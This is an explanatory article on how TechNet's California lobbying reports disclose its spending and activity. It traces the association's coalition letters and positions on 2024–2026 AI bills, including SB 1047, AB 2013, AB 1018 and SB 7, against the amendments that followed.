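# TechNet's lobbying reports on California AI bills, 2024–2025

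## What TechNet's lobbying reports disclose and what they leave out

TechNet, registered as Technology Network, is an American trade association of technology companies that lobbies Congress and state governments. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) groups it with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, trade associations that together represent many of Silicon Valley's biggest firms. Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, speaks for it on state bills. In the summer of 2024, Dylan Hoffman gave most of its testimony to California legislative committees.

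Under California law, an organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm to influence the Legislature or state agencies is a "lobbyist employer". It must report every quarter what it lobbied on and what it paid. The Secretary of State publishes the reports in Cal-Access, a public database of campaign and lobbying filings. TechNet's reports for 2024 and 2025 cover a busy period for AI legislation. Legislators have considered more than 50 AI bills since December 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the news organisation CalMatters. Eight bills from the two sessions show the range (SB stands for Senate Bill, AB for Assembly Bill).

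| Bill | Session | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2023–24 | Safety duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
| AB 2930 | 2023–24 | Discrimination by automated decision systems, software that makes or assists decisions about people, such as hiring | No final vote before the session closed in August 2024 |
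| AB 2013 | 2023–24 | Public summaries of the data behind generative AI systems | Law, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 2025–26 | Published safety practices and incident reports from frontier developers | Law, September 2025 |
| AB 1018 | 2025–26 | Duties for developers and users of automated decision systems | No final vote in 2025; back in narrower form in August 2026 |
| AB 1064 | 2025–26 | Limits on offering children companion chatbots, AI systems that hold continuing, human-like conversations to meet social needs | Governor's veto, October 2025 |
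| SB 243 | 2025–26 | Disclosure and self-harm safeguards for companion chatbots | Law, October 2025 |
| SB 7 | 2025–26 | Employers' use of automated decision systems | Governor's veto, October 2025 |

AB 1018 has the least settled history. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, brought it back from the inactive file with amendments that substantially narrowed it, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The bill seems to have stopped at third reading, the step before a floor vote. On 12 September 2026, after the session had closed, LegiScan's *CA AB1018* (2026) still listed the 30 August order to third reading as the last action.

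### Form 635, part by part

Lobbyist employers file *Form 635*, issued by the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces California's campaign and lobbying law. The quarterly reports are due on 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January, and late filers owe $10 a day.

That calendar is awkward for anyone following a bill, because reports for July to September, the busiest quarter, are not due until 31 October, after the Legislature and the governor have acted. The Legislature takes its final votes in late August or September, and the governor signs or vetoes bills by the end of September or the middle of October, depending on the year. When Lima-Strong wrote on 23 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided on AB 1064 and SB 243, and the quarter's reports were not due for another five weeks.

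Part I of the form lists the bills and agency actions that the filer "actively lobbied" during the quarter. A bill qualifies if one of the filer's owners, officers or employees, or a lobbying firm under contract to it, communicated directly with a qualifying official to influence the bill, or if the filer directed one of them to do so. Filers must leave off bills that died before the quarter began and bills they only monitored. They may give bill numbers or a brief description. They do not have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill, what change they wanted, or which officials they spoke to.

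Part II names the in-house lobbyists, each of whom attaches a personal report of gifts and campaign contributions. Part III lists payments, and its first section gives a single figure for the combined pay of all in-house lobbyists. That figure covers only the share of their time that the employer attributes to lobbying the state. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a chapter of its lobbying manual, includes a model memo in which an employer counts 75 per cent of a lobbyist's time in three quarters and 10 per cent in the fourth. Employers keep such memos in their own records, so a reader of the form sees only the resulting figure and cannot check how the employer divided the time.

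The reports then list payments to each outside lobbying firm, with a running total since the start of the two-year session. The filer must list every firm with authority to lobby for it, including firms it paid nothing that quarter. Meals, gifts and other benefits to officials have their own section.

The rest is reported under "other payments to influence", which filers break down on an attachment, Form 640. They list each payment of $2,500 or more with the payee's name and a code for its main purpose, such as research, advertising (TechNet bought advertisements against AB 1064 in 2025) or public affairs, which includes coalition building and grassroots campaigns. They report overhead as one lump sum and smaller payments as another. Employees who are not lobbyists count only if they spend at least a tenth of their time in a month on lobbying, so the figures omit a policy analyst who occasionally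 drafts a letter to a committee.

Part IV covers campaign contributions of $100 or more to state candidates and officeholders. An association with its own political committee, as TechNet has, can complete most of this part by giving the committee's name and number, so readers must look up the contributions in the committee's campaign filings. Transparency USA's *Technology Network (Technet) California PAC* lists $46,583 in contributions to the committee, with Google ($12,800) and Amazon ($10,000) the largest donors. The committee gave money to legislators including Blanca Rubio ($4,000) and the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas ($3,500).

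Lobbying coalitions use the same form. Under the law, a lobbying coalition is a group of ten or more people or organisations that pool money to employ a lobbyist or hire a lobbying firm. It must attach a list of its members and the amount each one paid, and a member that is itself a lobbyist employer also reports its payment. TechNet often signs joint letters to lawmakers with other organisations, but signing a letter does not make the signatories a lobbying coalition, because it does not involve pooling money.

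An ordinary trade association has no equivalent duty to name its funders on Form 635. The funders don't report their dues either, because the Fair Political Practices Commission does not treat a company's dues to a genuine trade association as payments to influence legislation. If a chipmaker pays dues to TechNet and TechNet spends part of them on lobbying in Sacramento, TechNet reports the spending without naming the chipmaker, and neither of them reports the dues.

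### The totals

TechNet spent nearly $200,000 lobbying the California Legislature in the first half of 2025, according to Lima-Strong's review of the state filings. The table also lists figures for four other groups from the same review and for four companies. The company figures cover the full year and come from the CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra.

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying total |
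|---|---|---|
| TechNet | January–June 2025 | nearly $200,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | January–June 2025 | nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | January–June 2025 | over $94,000 |
| CCIA | January–June 2025 | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups | January–June 2025 | $40,000 |
| Meta | 2025 | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | 2025 | over $3.5 million |
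| Anthropic | 2025 | over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $155,000 |

TechNet was a large spender among the advocacy groups. It spent about as much as the Chamber of Progress and about twice as much as Common Sense Media, which backed AB 1064. Its spending was small compared with that of the largest companies, and smaller still compared with the state total. Organisations spent a record $545 million on lobbying in California in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry trade association, accounted for more than $17.3 million of that, CalMatters (2025) reported.

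Doubling TechNet's figure for the first half of 2025 would be a poor way to estimate its spending for the full year. That period ended on 30 June, before the final votes on any of the 2025 bills, and spending tends to rise afterwards. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that Google's and Meta's totals both jumped in the second half of 2025. The Chamber of Progress paid one of its lobbying firms, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, $15,000 in the second quarter of 2024 and $45,000 in the third. TechNet's spending may have risen in the same way. Its quarterly reports for all of 2024 and the second half of 2025 would show whether it did, but Lima-Strong's review doesn't cover those periods.

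Lobbying spending in one quarter can exceed the total for the rest of the year. Google reported $10.7 million for July to September 2024, according to LAist, after averaging about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two quarters.

Adding up the reports of companies and groups would not give the industry's total lobbying spending. A company's total includes its payments to lobbying coalitions, and the coalitions report the same dollars again when they spend them on lobbyists. But the company's report leaves out ordinary trade association dues, so its total can understate what it puts into lobbying.

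### Why no sum belongs to a single bill

The Commission's manual contains a specimen Form 635 for an invented association. In one quarter it lobbies on five bills and one regulation, and it reports the following amounts:

| Section | Amount |
|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
| Lobbying firms | $9,000.00 |
| Benefits to officials | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments | $32,919.12 |
| Grand total | $116,556.96 |

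The form doesn't show how much TechNet spent on each bill. TechNet would have filed the same report whether it spent $100,000 fighting one bill and a few hours on each of the rest or divided its effort evenly. Dividing the total by the six items listed gives about $19,400 each, but that average doesn't show what it spent on any of them.

Such a division would fit TechNet's own work badly. On 2 July 2024, Hoffman testified for TechNet on at least eight bills before two committees, according to CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a page in the Digital Democracy database that tracks state legislation. The bills dealt with subjects as different as search warrants, neural data, pupils' use of social media and the state's purchasing of automated decision systems. One day of one lobbyist's salary covered the testimony on all of them. The nearly $200,000 of early 2025 is just as hard to divide. TechNet was active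 on AB 1064, SB 243 and numerous other technology bills, and the share that went to either of those two, or to AI as a subject, could be almost any fraction of the total.

Reports from lobbying firms can narrow the range a little. Each firm files its own quarterly form, which lists the bills it worked on and the payment it received for each client. In the specimen, the outside firm worked on only three of the association's five bills, so its $9,000 was for work on those three. Real filings sometimes allow the same inference. In the third quarter of 2024, Meta's own report listed 30 bills. One of its firms, Public Policy Advocates, received $31,250 and listed only SB 1047, a social media bill (SB 976), and draft privacy regulations. How that payment was split among the three is unknown. Firm reports are less helpful for an association that relies heavily on in-house staff, because they don't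 include staff pay.

At a conference in February 2026, Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064 and AB 1018, said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the 2025 session to fight her. These forms cannot confirm that claim. The Daily Journal looked at the filings and found the numbers hard to verify precisely, though the size and timing of Google's and Meta's spending suggested she had a point. Filings can show whether a firm is new. Amazon reported paying the firm Boot Advocacy $37,500 for the third quarter of 2024, and the running total for the session was the same, so the payments had just begun. But the firm listed 12 bills, and the form covers a whole quarter, so it does not show how much Amazon spent on any one bill or in any one week.

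Google's surge in lobbying spending in 2024 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. LAist linked the surge to a fight over whether Google would have to pay news outlets for their content. The later analysis in Piedmont Exedra describes the year's spending as an effort to defeat both that proposal and AI regulation. The filings are consistent with both accounts.

### Which bills the filings name, and how far to trust a list

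Filers can disclose their positions on bills, but most give only bill numbers. The California Land Title Association, which represents title insurers, sorts bills by its position. Its report for April to June 2024, in California Target Book's *AB 1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, lists SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 2013 under "Oppose". In the next quarter's report, AB 2013 had moved to "Oppose Unless Amended", meaning the association would drop its opposition if the bill's author made stated changes, and the privacy bill AB 1008 had moved from "Oppose" to "Neutral". A reader could follow that negotiation from the filings alone. By contrast, CCIA's report for July to September 2024 lists SB 1047 and AB 2930 among 25 bills without indicating whether CCIA wanted them to pass.

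California Target Book, a political data service, builds tables of this kind by searching the text of filings for a bill's number. The search can miss lobbying, so a missing row is not evidence that TechNet was uninvolved. TechNet opposed SB 976, and Hoffman testified on it before legislators in July 2024. Yet California Target Book's *SB 976 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* has no row for TechNet, though it lists Meta, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet may have described the bill without its number, or the search may have failed to read the entry. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $83.5 million in Q1 2026* cautions that extracting figures from Cal-Access is imperfect.

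The tables can also overstate lobbying on AI bills. Bill numbers start again with each session, and the filings do not state the session, so "SB 53" in a report from early 2024 is a different bill from the AI law of 2025. Legislators can also replace a bill's contents partway through a session. Zoos and solar companies appear in the table for AB 1008 because in 2023 it was a bill on the western Joshua tree. Some filers also seem to reuse old lists of bills. Amazon's report for October to December 2024 still names SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in September, and AB 2930, which had failed in August.

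The filing itself is the most reliable check. The Cal-Access search accepts partial names, and both "Technology Network" and "TechNet" are worth trying because CalMatters has matched 11 name variants to the association and its political committee. The California Secretary of State has also developed a new version of Cal-Access that replaces a long PDF with a searchable online directory of lobbyists and their employers.

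The evidence that TechNet lobbied on the eight bills varies in quality. For AB 1064 and SB 243, it comes from TechNet's filings, through Lima-Strong's review of the first half of 2025. For SB 1047, it comes from the CalMatters database, which lists TechNet as "Against" based on testimony and written positions submitted to committees rather than Form 635. For AB 2930, AB 2013, SB 53, AB 1018 and SB 7, it comes from letters and public statements. An association that writes to a committee about a pending bill would ordinarily have to list that bill in its report for the quarter, so TechNet's reports probably name most or all of these five. That inference is weaker if TechNet only signed a letter that another organisation drafted and delivered.

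## Automated decision bills and the joint letters against them (AB 2930, AB 1018, SB 7)

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan has tried three times to regulate automated decision systems. Her 2023 bill, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for their cost. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, was substantially the same and died on the Senate floor without a vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She introduced a third version, AB 1018, in 2025. That year Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, a narrower bill about employers.

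TechNet's objections to AB 1018 are the best documented. TechNet signed a long joint letter against the bill in August 2025, and readers can check the letter's claims against the bill's text, the committ
analyses and the later amendments.

### What the bills required

AB 2930 and AB 1018 divided duties between developers, who build a system, and deployers, the businesses, employers and public agencies that use it to make decisions about people. A company that writes tenant-scoring software is a developer, and a landlord who uses the scores is a deployer.

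Under AB 2930, developers and deployers of automated decision systems would have had to carry out impact assessments looking for "algorithmic discrimination", which the bill defined as unlawful discrimination. People would have gained the right to know when and how a system was used on them, and to opt out. The bill applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning they could alter its outcome. The final version covered only employment.

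AB 1018 returned to the wider scope, and its April 2025 version covered 14 areas, from jobs, housing and credit to elections and internet access. Developers would have had to evaluate each system before release and at least once a year afterwards. They would have recorded its expected accuracy, whether they intended it to treat protected groups differently, and whether it was likely to affect those groups differently. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance.

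Deployers would have had to give people written notice before a decision and a chance to opt out. They would have had to provide a second notice within five days of the decision, then give the person 30 days to correct the data or appeal. A deployer whose system affected 6,000 people or more in three years would also have had to hire an auditor to study its actual effects.

AB 1018 added audits and changed the test for which systems were covered, according to a comparison by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The bill replaced the "substantial factor" test with one that covered any system used to "make or facilitate" a decision. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee, so the analysis comes from her own staff, though they concede several points to her opponents.

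SB 7 would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' written notice before introducing an automated decision system, and another notice after using it on them. It would have let workers correct their data and appeal decisions. It would also have restricted some uses, including relying mainly on customer ratings to judge a worker.

### The letter of 13 August 2025

The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee five days before the committee's hearing on AB 1018. TechNet keeps a copy of the letter on its website. The signature pages list 23 organisations, including insurers, staffing agencies, advertisers, builders and the College Board. TechNet is listed last, represented by Robert Boykin.

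The signers had a long list of main demands, which they called "minimal changes". They wanted an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, because the bill applied even to businesses with no employees. They also wanted to limit the bill to high-risk systems and delete the notice requirements entirely, along with the rights to correct data and to appeal.

The signers' best example against the notices came from staffing agencies. A recruiter's search of a résumé database can return thousands of people, and software then picks a few. They argued that the agency would owe a personal explanation to everyone the software passed over, including people who never applied for the job.

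TechNet and its co-signers argued that very few firms, possibly only one, could do the audits. They also objected that developers would have to give trade secrets to auditors who were not bound by any professional standards. They proposed that developers assess themselves instead, with the threat of penalties to deter dishonest assessments.

They also objected to the size of those penalties. Courts could award up to $25,000 per violation without proof of harm, whereas California's privacy law sets a maximum of $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation. AB 1018 did not make clear what counted as one violation. If a defective notice went to 1,000 applicants and each applicant counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

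The committee staff had already answered an earlier version of most of these points in April. They wrote that the bill set its threshold for deployers' audits by the number of people affected because a start-up with a few employees may create a widely used system. They saw no reason to think notices would be unworkable in every setting, but accepted that appeals were harder, since an employer cannot easily undo a decision once someone else has the job. They also agreed that audits could be costly and that the meaning of "violation" might need clarifying. The Senate Judiciary Committee made a fuller case for audits in July, arguing that audits set a common standard, so that companies do not compete by skimping on safety checks, and leave a record for regulators and courts.

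Supporters, led by the Service Employees International Union California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, argued that the harm was already happening. They wrote that some banks' lending models were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. That seems to overstate the investigation they relied on, by the news organisation The Markup. According to the Assembly committee's account, the investigation found that Black applicants were 80 per cent more likely to be rejected.

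### Is existing discrimination law enough?

The signers argued that California needs no new standard for discrimination by software, because its civil rights laws apply regardless of what tool an employer or lender uses. They said they had offered the year before to sponsor a bill making this explicit. The committee staff did not dispute the legal point but were concerned that people can hardly sue over discrimination they have no way to discover.

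Amazon trained experimental recruiting software on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and the software marked women down. Amazon's specialists found the bias in 2015, but a rejected applicant would have had no way to detect it. Under AB 1018, the developer would have had to test for such effects before release, and the results could have served as evidence in a lawsuit under existing laws.

Discrimination law also offers little help against a system that is simply inaccurate. The Assembly analysis cites a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. AB 1018 would have required developers to document accuracy as well as bias, and the signers' argument does not apply to the accuracy requirement.

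The signers had a stronger argument about AB 1018's definitions. The bill defined "disparate impact" as any differential effect on a group that shares a protected characteristic. The signers pointed out that in employment cases the effect must be disproportionate and adverse. A company might therefore have had to report effects that no court would recognise as disparate impact.

The signers also objected to a clause on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by businesses and generally requires proof of intent. The clause made compliance with AB 1018 relevant, though not conclusive, in Unruh cases. The signers feared that a mere error in an assessment could become evidence of intentional discrimination. The staff called the clause a truism about evidence, which leaves it unclear why the bill needed it. By the time of the August letter, Bauer-Kahan had limited the definitions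 to internal compliance and record keeping, which eased the worry about lawsuits but did not resolve the mismatch in terms.

### Would calendars and call routing count?

The signers also warned that the bill would cover everyday tools. They asked whether a business would be using an automated decision system if it checked a calendar before offering someone an interview, or if it used technology to route callers to the right department of a medical centre.

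The 2025 text covered only tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. To be covered, a tool also had to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assisted or replaced human discretion and materially affected people. It also had to make or facilitate a decision that materially affected the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of something on the bill's list, such as a job or health care. Databases and calculators were exempt.

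An ordinary calendar doesn't meet these tests, because it shows which slots are free without scoring or classifying anyone. Scheduling software that ranked patients by how likely they were to miss an appointment could well meet them, but the bill was meant to cover that kind of system.

The call-routing example is stronger. A system that uses speech recognition to sort callers classifies them and does a receptionist's job. Where the call goes may also affect how soon someone sees a doctor. Whether the bill covered it would depend largely on the word "materially". The committee staff conceded in April that the definitions "arguably encompass technologies that pose little threat of discrimination".

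The signers wanted to narrow the bill to systems that fully replace human decision-making, with nobody able to intervene. California's existing definition of a "high-risk" system is much broader and includes software that only assists a human decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The signers' version would not have covered software that ranked résumés, as long as a recruiter made the final choice.

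By August 2026 the bill addressed this differently, covering only systems that took in personal information about someone and used it to evaluate that person or predict outcomes specific to them. That definition plainly excludes calendars, and it probably excludes a phone system that sorts calls by what the caller needs.

### Which demands the author met

Bauer-Kahan made the first large concessions in July 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis ties them directly to the Chamber coalition's objections. She removed the right to opt out, dropped the audit requirement for deployers, delayed developers' audits until 2030 and reduced the number of local prosecutors who could sue.

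The August letter contained more demands, but Senate Appropriations still approved AB 1018 by 5 votes to 2 on 29 August 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The bill then went to the Senate's inactive file until Bauer-Kahan revived it in August 2026. The table compares the letter's demands with the bill's text of 28 August 2026, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026).

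| Demand in the August 2025 letter | AB 1018 a year later |
|---|---|
| Exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees | Mostly refused: only the correction and appeal rights had a size limit, and they applied above 25 employees |
| Cover only high-risk systems | Partly met: the bill covered seven areas and required profiling of a person, but still reached systems that assist a human |
| Delete the notices | Partly met: a general notice on a website was enough before a decision, and a personal one was due only after an adverse outcome |
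| Delete the correction and appeal rights | Partly met: they applied only after an adverse outcome |
| Delete third-party audits | Met |
| Reduce penalties and allow 60 days to fix violations | Partly met: the $25,000 maximum stayed, with a 60-day period to fix most first violations until 2030 |
| Let only the Attorney General enforce the law | Met |
| Cut record keeping from ten years to one | Partly met: five years |

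The bill also exempted résumé sorting based on genuine job qualifications from the requirement to give notice after a decision. This exemption addressed much of the staffing agencies' complaint.

The author gave up more on testing than the signers had asked for. The signers had opposed outside audits but accepted that developers could assess their own systems. The 2026 text dropped those self-assessments too, leaving developers mainly to supply instructions and technical information. The remaining bill was largely about notices, corrections and appeals, which the signers had wanted to delete.

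These changes can't all be credited to TechNet. More than 60 organisations had registered opposition by July 2025, including hospitals and lenders with their own demands, and several of the 2026 changes were exemptions for health care and finance. The Orange County Business Council called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because businesses would still face a separate set of California rules and the risk of lawsuits. TechNet's letter predates the amendments, so it doesn't show whether TechNet took the same view.

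CalMatters' record, like LegiScan's, shows no floor vote on the narrowed bill before the session ended on 31 August 2026.

### SB 7's veto and its successor

The Legislature passed SB 7, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He called its restrictions overly broad, citing the limit on customer ratings, which can help an employer reward good work. He also wanted to see how new state privacy regulations on automated decisions worked before adding a law. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) quotes his message in its analysis of SB 947, the bill McNerney introduced to replace SB 7.

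SB 947 left out job applicants and the notice before use, and focused on discipline and dismissal. In other respects the March 2026 version was stricter than SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed. It would have required a person to investigate independently whenever a system "assists" a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker, while SB 7 had required a review of other evidence only where the employer relied primarily on the system. A coalition of employer groups, including the Chamber, complained that SB 947 treated a system that contributed 1 per cent of a decision like one that contributed 99 per cent. The committee lists TechNet among the bill's opponents.

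The employers largely won that point. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that, under the version that passed, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and a person must corroborate the system's output if they rely primarily on it. The employer must then tell the worker that the system was used and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. No other American state bans sole reliance on automated systems for these decisions.

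The workers' right to sue in the March version also seems to have been removed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identifies a new private right to sue in only one of the session's AI and privacy bills, a law on children's use of chatbots. The Chamber, which led the opposition, still objected that SB 947's definitions were too broad. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

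### When TechNet organises and when it joins

One organisation usually writes a coalition letter and others sign it. The LA Chamber, a business association in Los Angeles, distinguishes the two roles in its table of bills, recording that it wrote a letter on one bill and joined a "CalChamber Coalition letter" on another.

The Chamber wrote the AB 1018 letter, and its policy advocate, Ronak Daylami, signed it "on behalf of" all 23 groups. The names are in alphabetical order, so TechNet's place at the end doesn't indicate its importance. The letter carries the label "Cost Driver". Two days later, a Chamber newsletter applied the same label to AB 1018 and other bills the Chamber opposed (CalChamber, 2025).

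In April, the Assembly committee had already quoted many of the passages in the August version, some of them word for word. The August version still warns that job applicants who opt out may miss urgent vacancies, even though an earlier page acknowledges that the bill's author had removed the opt-out. The Chamber seems to have updated one document as the bill moved from committee to committee.

A letter with so many signers also has to avoid disputes between them. TechNet's members include companies that develop automated systems, while staffing agencies and insurers mostly use them. The letter presents both the developer's and the deployer's case on who should be liable for a discriminatory system, without choosing between them. TechNet's signature shows that it accepted the text, but not which demands mattered most to it or whether it wrote any of them.

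TechNet led the joint letter on SB 771, a 2025 bill that would have exposed social media platforms to large penalties over content posted by users. TechNet (2025) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 9 July, on its own letterhead, and the letter opens with "TechNet and the following organizations". It describes TechNet's membership and gives Boykin's contact details for questions. Boykin signed first, followed by Daylami for the Chamber and Aodhan Downey for CCIA. All three names also appear on the AB 1018 letter.

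The arguments also related more directly to TechNet's own business. The signers said that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability, and that the bill probably conflicted with the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most claims over users' posts.

These letters suggest that TechNet organises the opposition when a bill is aimed at technology companies, and joins the Chamber when a bill would affect all kinds of employers. The Chamber's leading role on SB 947 fits that pattern, but a few cases from two years can't establish a rule. A letter's opening sentence, letterhead and contact details are better evidence of who organised it than the website that hosts it, since TechNet hosts the Chamber's letter on AB 1018 and CCIA hosts TechNet's on SB 771.

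The evidence of TechNet's position on AB 2930 and SB 7 is only indirect. The AB 1018 letter says that "we" raised the same objections to AB 331 and AB 2930, but it does not list who signed the earlier letters, and the group may have changed since then. TechNet's opposition to SB 947 makes it likely, but not certain, that it also opposed SB 7. The committee analyses of AB 2930 and SB 7 are the best places to check, because they list registered supporters and opponents.

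## Bills on AI developers (SB 1047, AB 2013, SB 53)

SB 1047, AB 2013 and SB 53 applied to companies that build AI models, rather than to the employers, landlords and lenders who use automated decision systems. TechNet opposed SB 1047 outright. It took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53 and initially on AB 2013, and was still listed as an opponent of AB 2013 days before the Legislature's final votes.

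### What SB 1047 would have required

The March 2024 version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models that performed about as well. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone create a biological or nuclear weapon. In doing so, the developer would have had to account for changes that other people might later make to the model.

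Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut the model down completely, report safety incidents, and certify their determinations to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to collect information on their customers. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later violations up to 30 per cent.

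### The letters of 26 March and 8 May 2024

TechNet signed both coalition letters against the bill, with Dylan Hoffman as its representative. Eight organisations signed the March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, hosted by CCIA (2024), and ten signed the May letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, hosted by the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce's Ronak Daylami signed both for the coalition, so TechNet does not always lead the opposition to bills aimed at technology companies.

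In March the signers argued that developers could not make the safety determination. A developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it, but the bill required the determination before training began. The signers called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models.

The catch-22 argument, which does not appear in the May letter, overstated the problem. The May letter describes what the bill required of a developer who could not make the determination, including keeping the ability to shut the model down. Such a developer could therefore train the model under extra safeguards.

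By then Wiener had replaced the mandatory determination with an optional "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim before training if the model met much the same test. The signers called this "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without the exemption still had the same duties. They had a point about the substance, but the change made it harder to describe the bill as a ban on training.

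Their stronger objection concerned open models. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot shut down other people's copies or monitor their use. The signers argued that the shutdown and incident-reporting duties would therefore deter developers from releasing open models, and that liability should fall on the person who intended harm. Wiener later limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

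The signers of both letters also argued for leaving safety to the federal government. In October 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order requiring developers of the riskiest models to notify the government when training them and to share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing testing guidelines. The signers wanted California to wait for that work because separate state standards could conflict with federal ones. But the federal rules they relied on rested on the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

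The May letter added arguments suited to a committee that examines costs. The signers expected the bill to cost the state tens of millions of dollars and to drive investment and tax revenue elsewhere. They also objected to the other April amendments. These removed the requirement that the Attorney General sue over a suspected violation, but allowed courts to award punitive damages. Developers would also have to set up an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who used it, with no stated end date.

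### The final bill and the veto

The Legislature's final version of SB 1047 differed a good deal from the one in the letters. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the successor bill, describes a final version that applied to models costing over $100 million to train. Developers had to adopt safety protocols before training but assess the model for critical harms before release, when they could test it. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and they had to hire outside auditors. A Board of Frontier Models replaced the Frontier Model Division.

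These changes addressed much of the objection about timing, but they could not satisfy signers who thought California should not legislate on the subject at all. When OpenAI raised the federal argument against the bill in August 2024, Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said that it had not acted and that he doubted it would.

In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, Governor Newsom agreed with the coalition on two points. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and the coalition had made almost the same argument in both letters. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings, much as the coalition complained that the bill regulated the technology rather than its risky uses.

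The governor rejected the coalition's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The passage does not mention certification before training. The overlap could mean that TechNet and its allies influenced him, but many other opponents also lobbied against SB 1047, and he could have reached the same view without them.

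### AB 2013 and the secrecy of training data

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013 required developers to post information about the data used to develop their AI systems, including its sources, whether it contained copyrighted or personal material, and whether any of it was artificially generated. TechNet had named Irwin "Legislator of the Year" in 2017, according to San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, but it opposed this bill, as did nearly every other major technology lobby.

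TechNet's first recorded position was "oppose unless amended", in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 30 April. The Chamber wrote the coalition's letter, whose signers were most concerned about trade secrets, because a developer's choice of data helps set its model apart. They also doubted that the disclosures would help anyone, since knowing what went into a model does not show how well it performs a particular task.

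The committee staff partly accepted the point about trade secrets. They thought each item might be harmless alone, but that competitors could combine the items to work out exactly what data a developer had used. Their amendment replaced a description of each dataset with a "high-level summary" of the datasets together. The staff were less receptive to the request to rule out private lawsuits, though the signers had some reason to make it. The bill named no enforcer, and the staff expected enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits by people who have lost money as well as by public prosecutors.

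In June the coalition, including TechNet, asked again for the bill to cover only high-risk systems. Its letter, as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), also asked for a definition of AI that refers to "varying levels of autonomy". The June version of the bill already had nearly those words, so the letter seems to have been partly out of date.

The table compares the coalition's requests with the final law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024).

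| Coalition's request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Protect trade secrets | Partly met: a high-level summary, with general ranges for the amount of data |
| Cover only high-risk systems | Refused, but the law covers only generative AI |
| Clarify and narrow what counts as training | Refused: testing, validating and fine-tuning still count |
| Narrow the definition of a developer | Partly met: systems built only for affiliated companies or a hospital's medical staff are outside it |
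| Exempt systems already in use | Partly met: only systems released before 2022 are exempt |
| Rule out private lawsuits | Refused: the law is silent on enforcement |

The 2022 cut-off gave developers little relief because ChatGPT and later chatbots all came out after it. Limiting the law to generative AI mattered more because it excluded the scoring and prediction tools that banks and insurers use.

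Irwin made the last of these changes on 19 August 2024. The next day's Senate analysis no longer listed the Chamber, CCIA, or the banking and insurance groups as opponents, so the amendments had apparently satisfied most of the coalition. Only TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, and SIIA were still listed as opposed.

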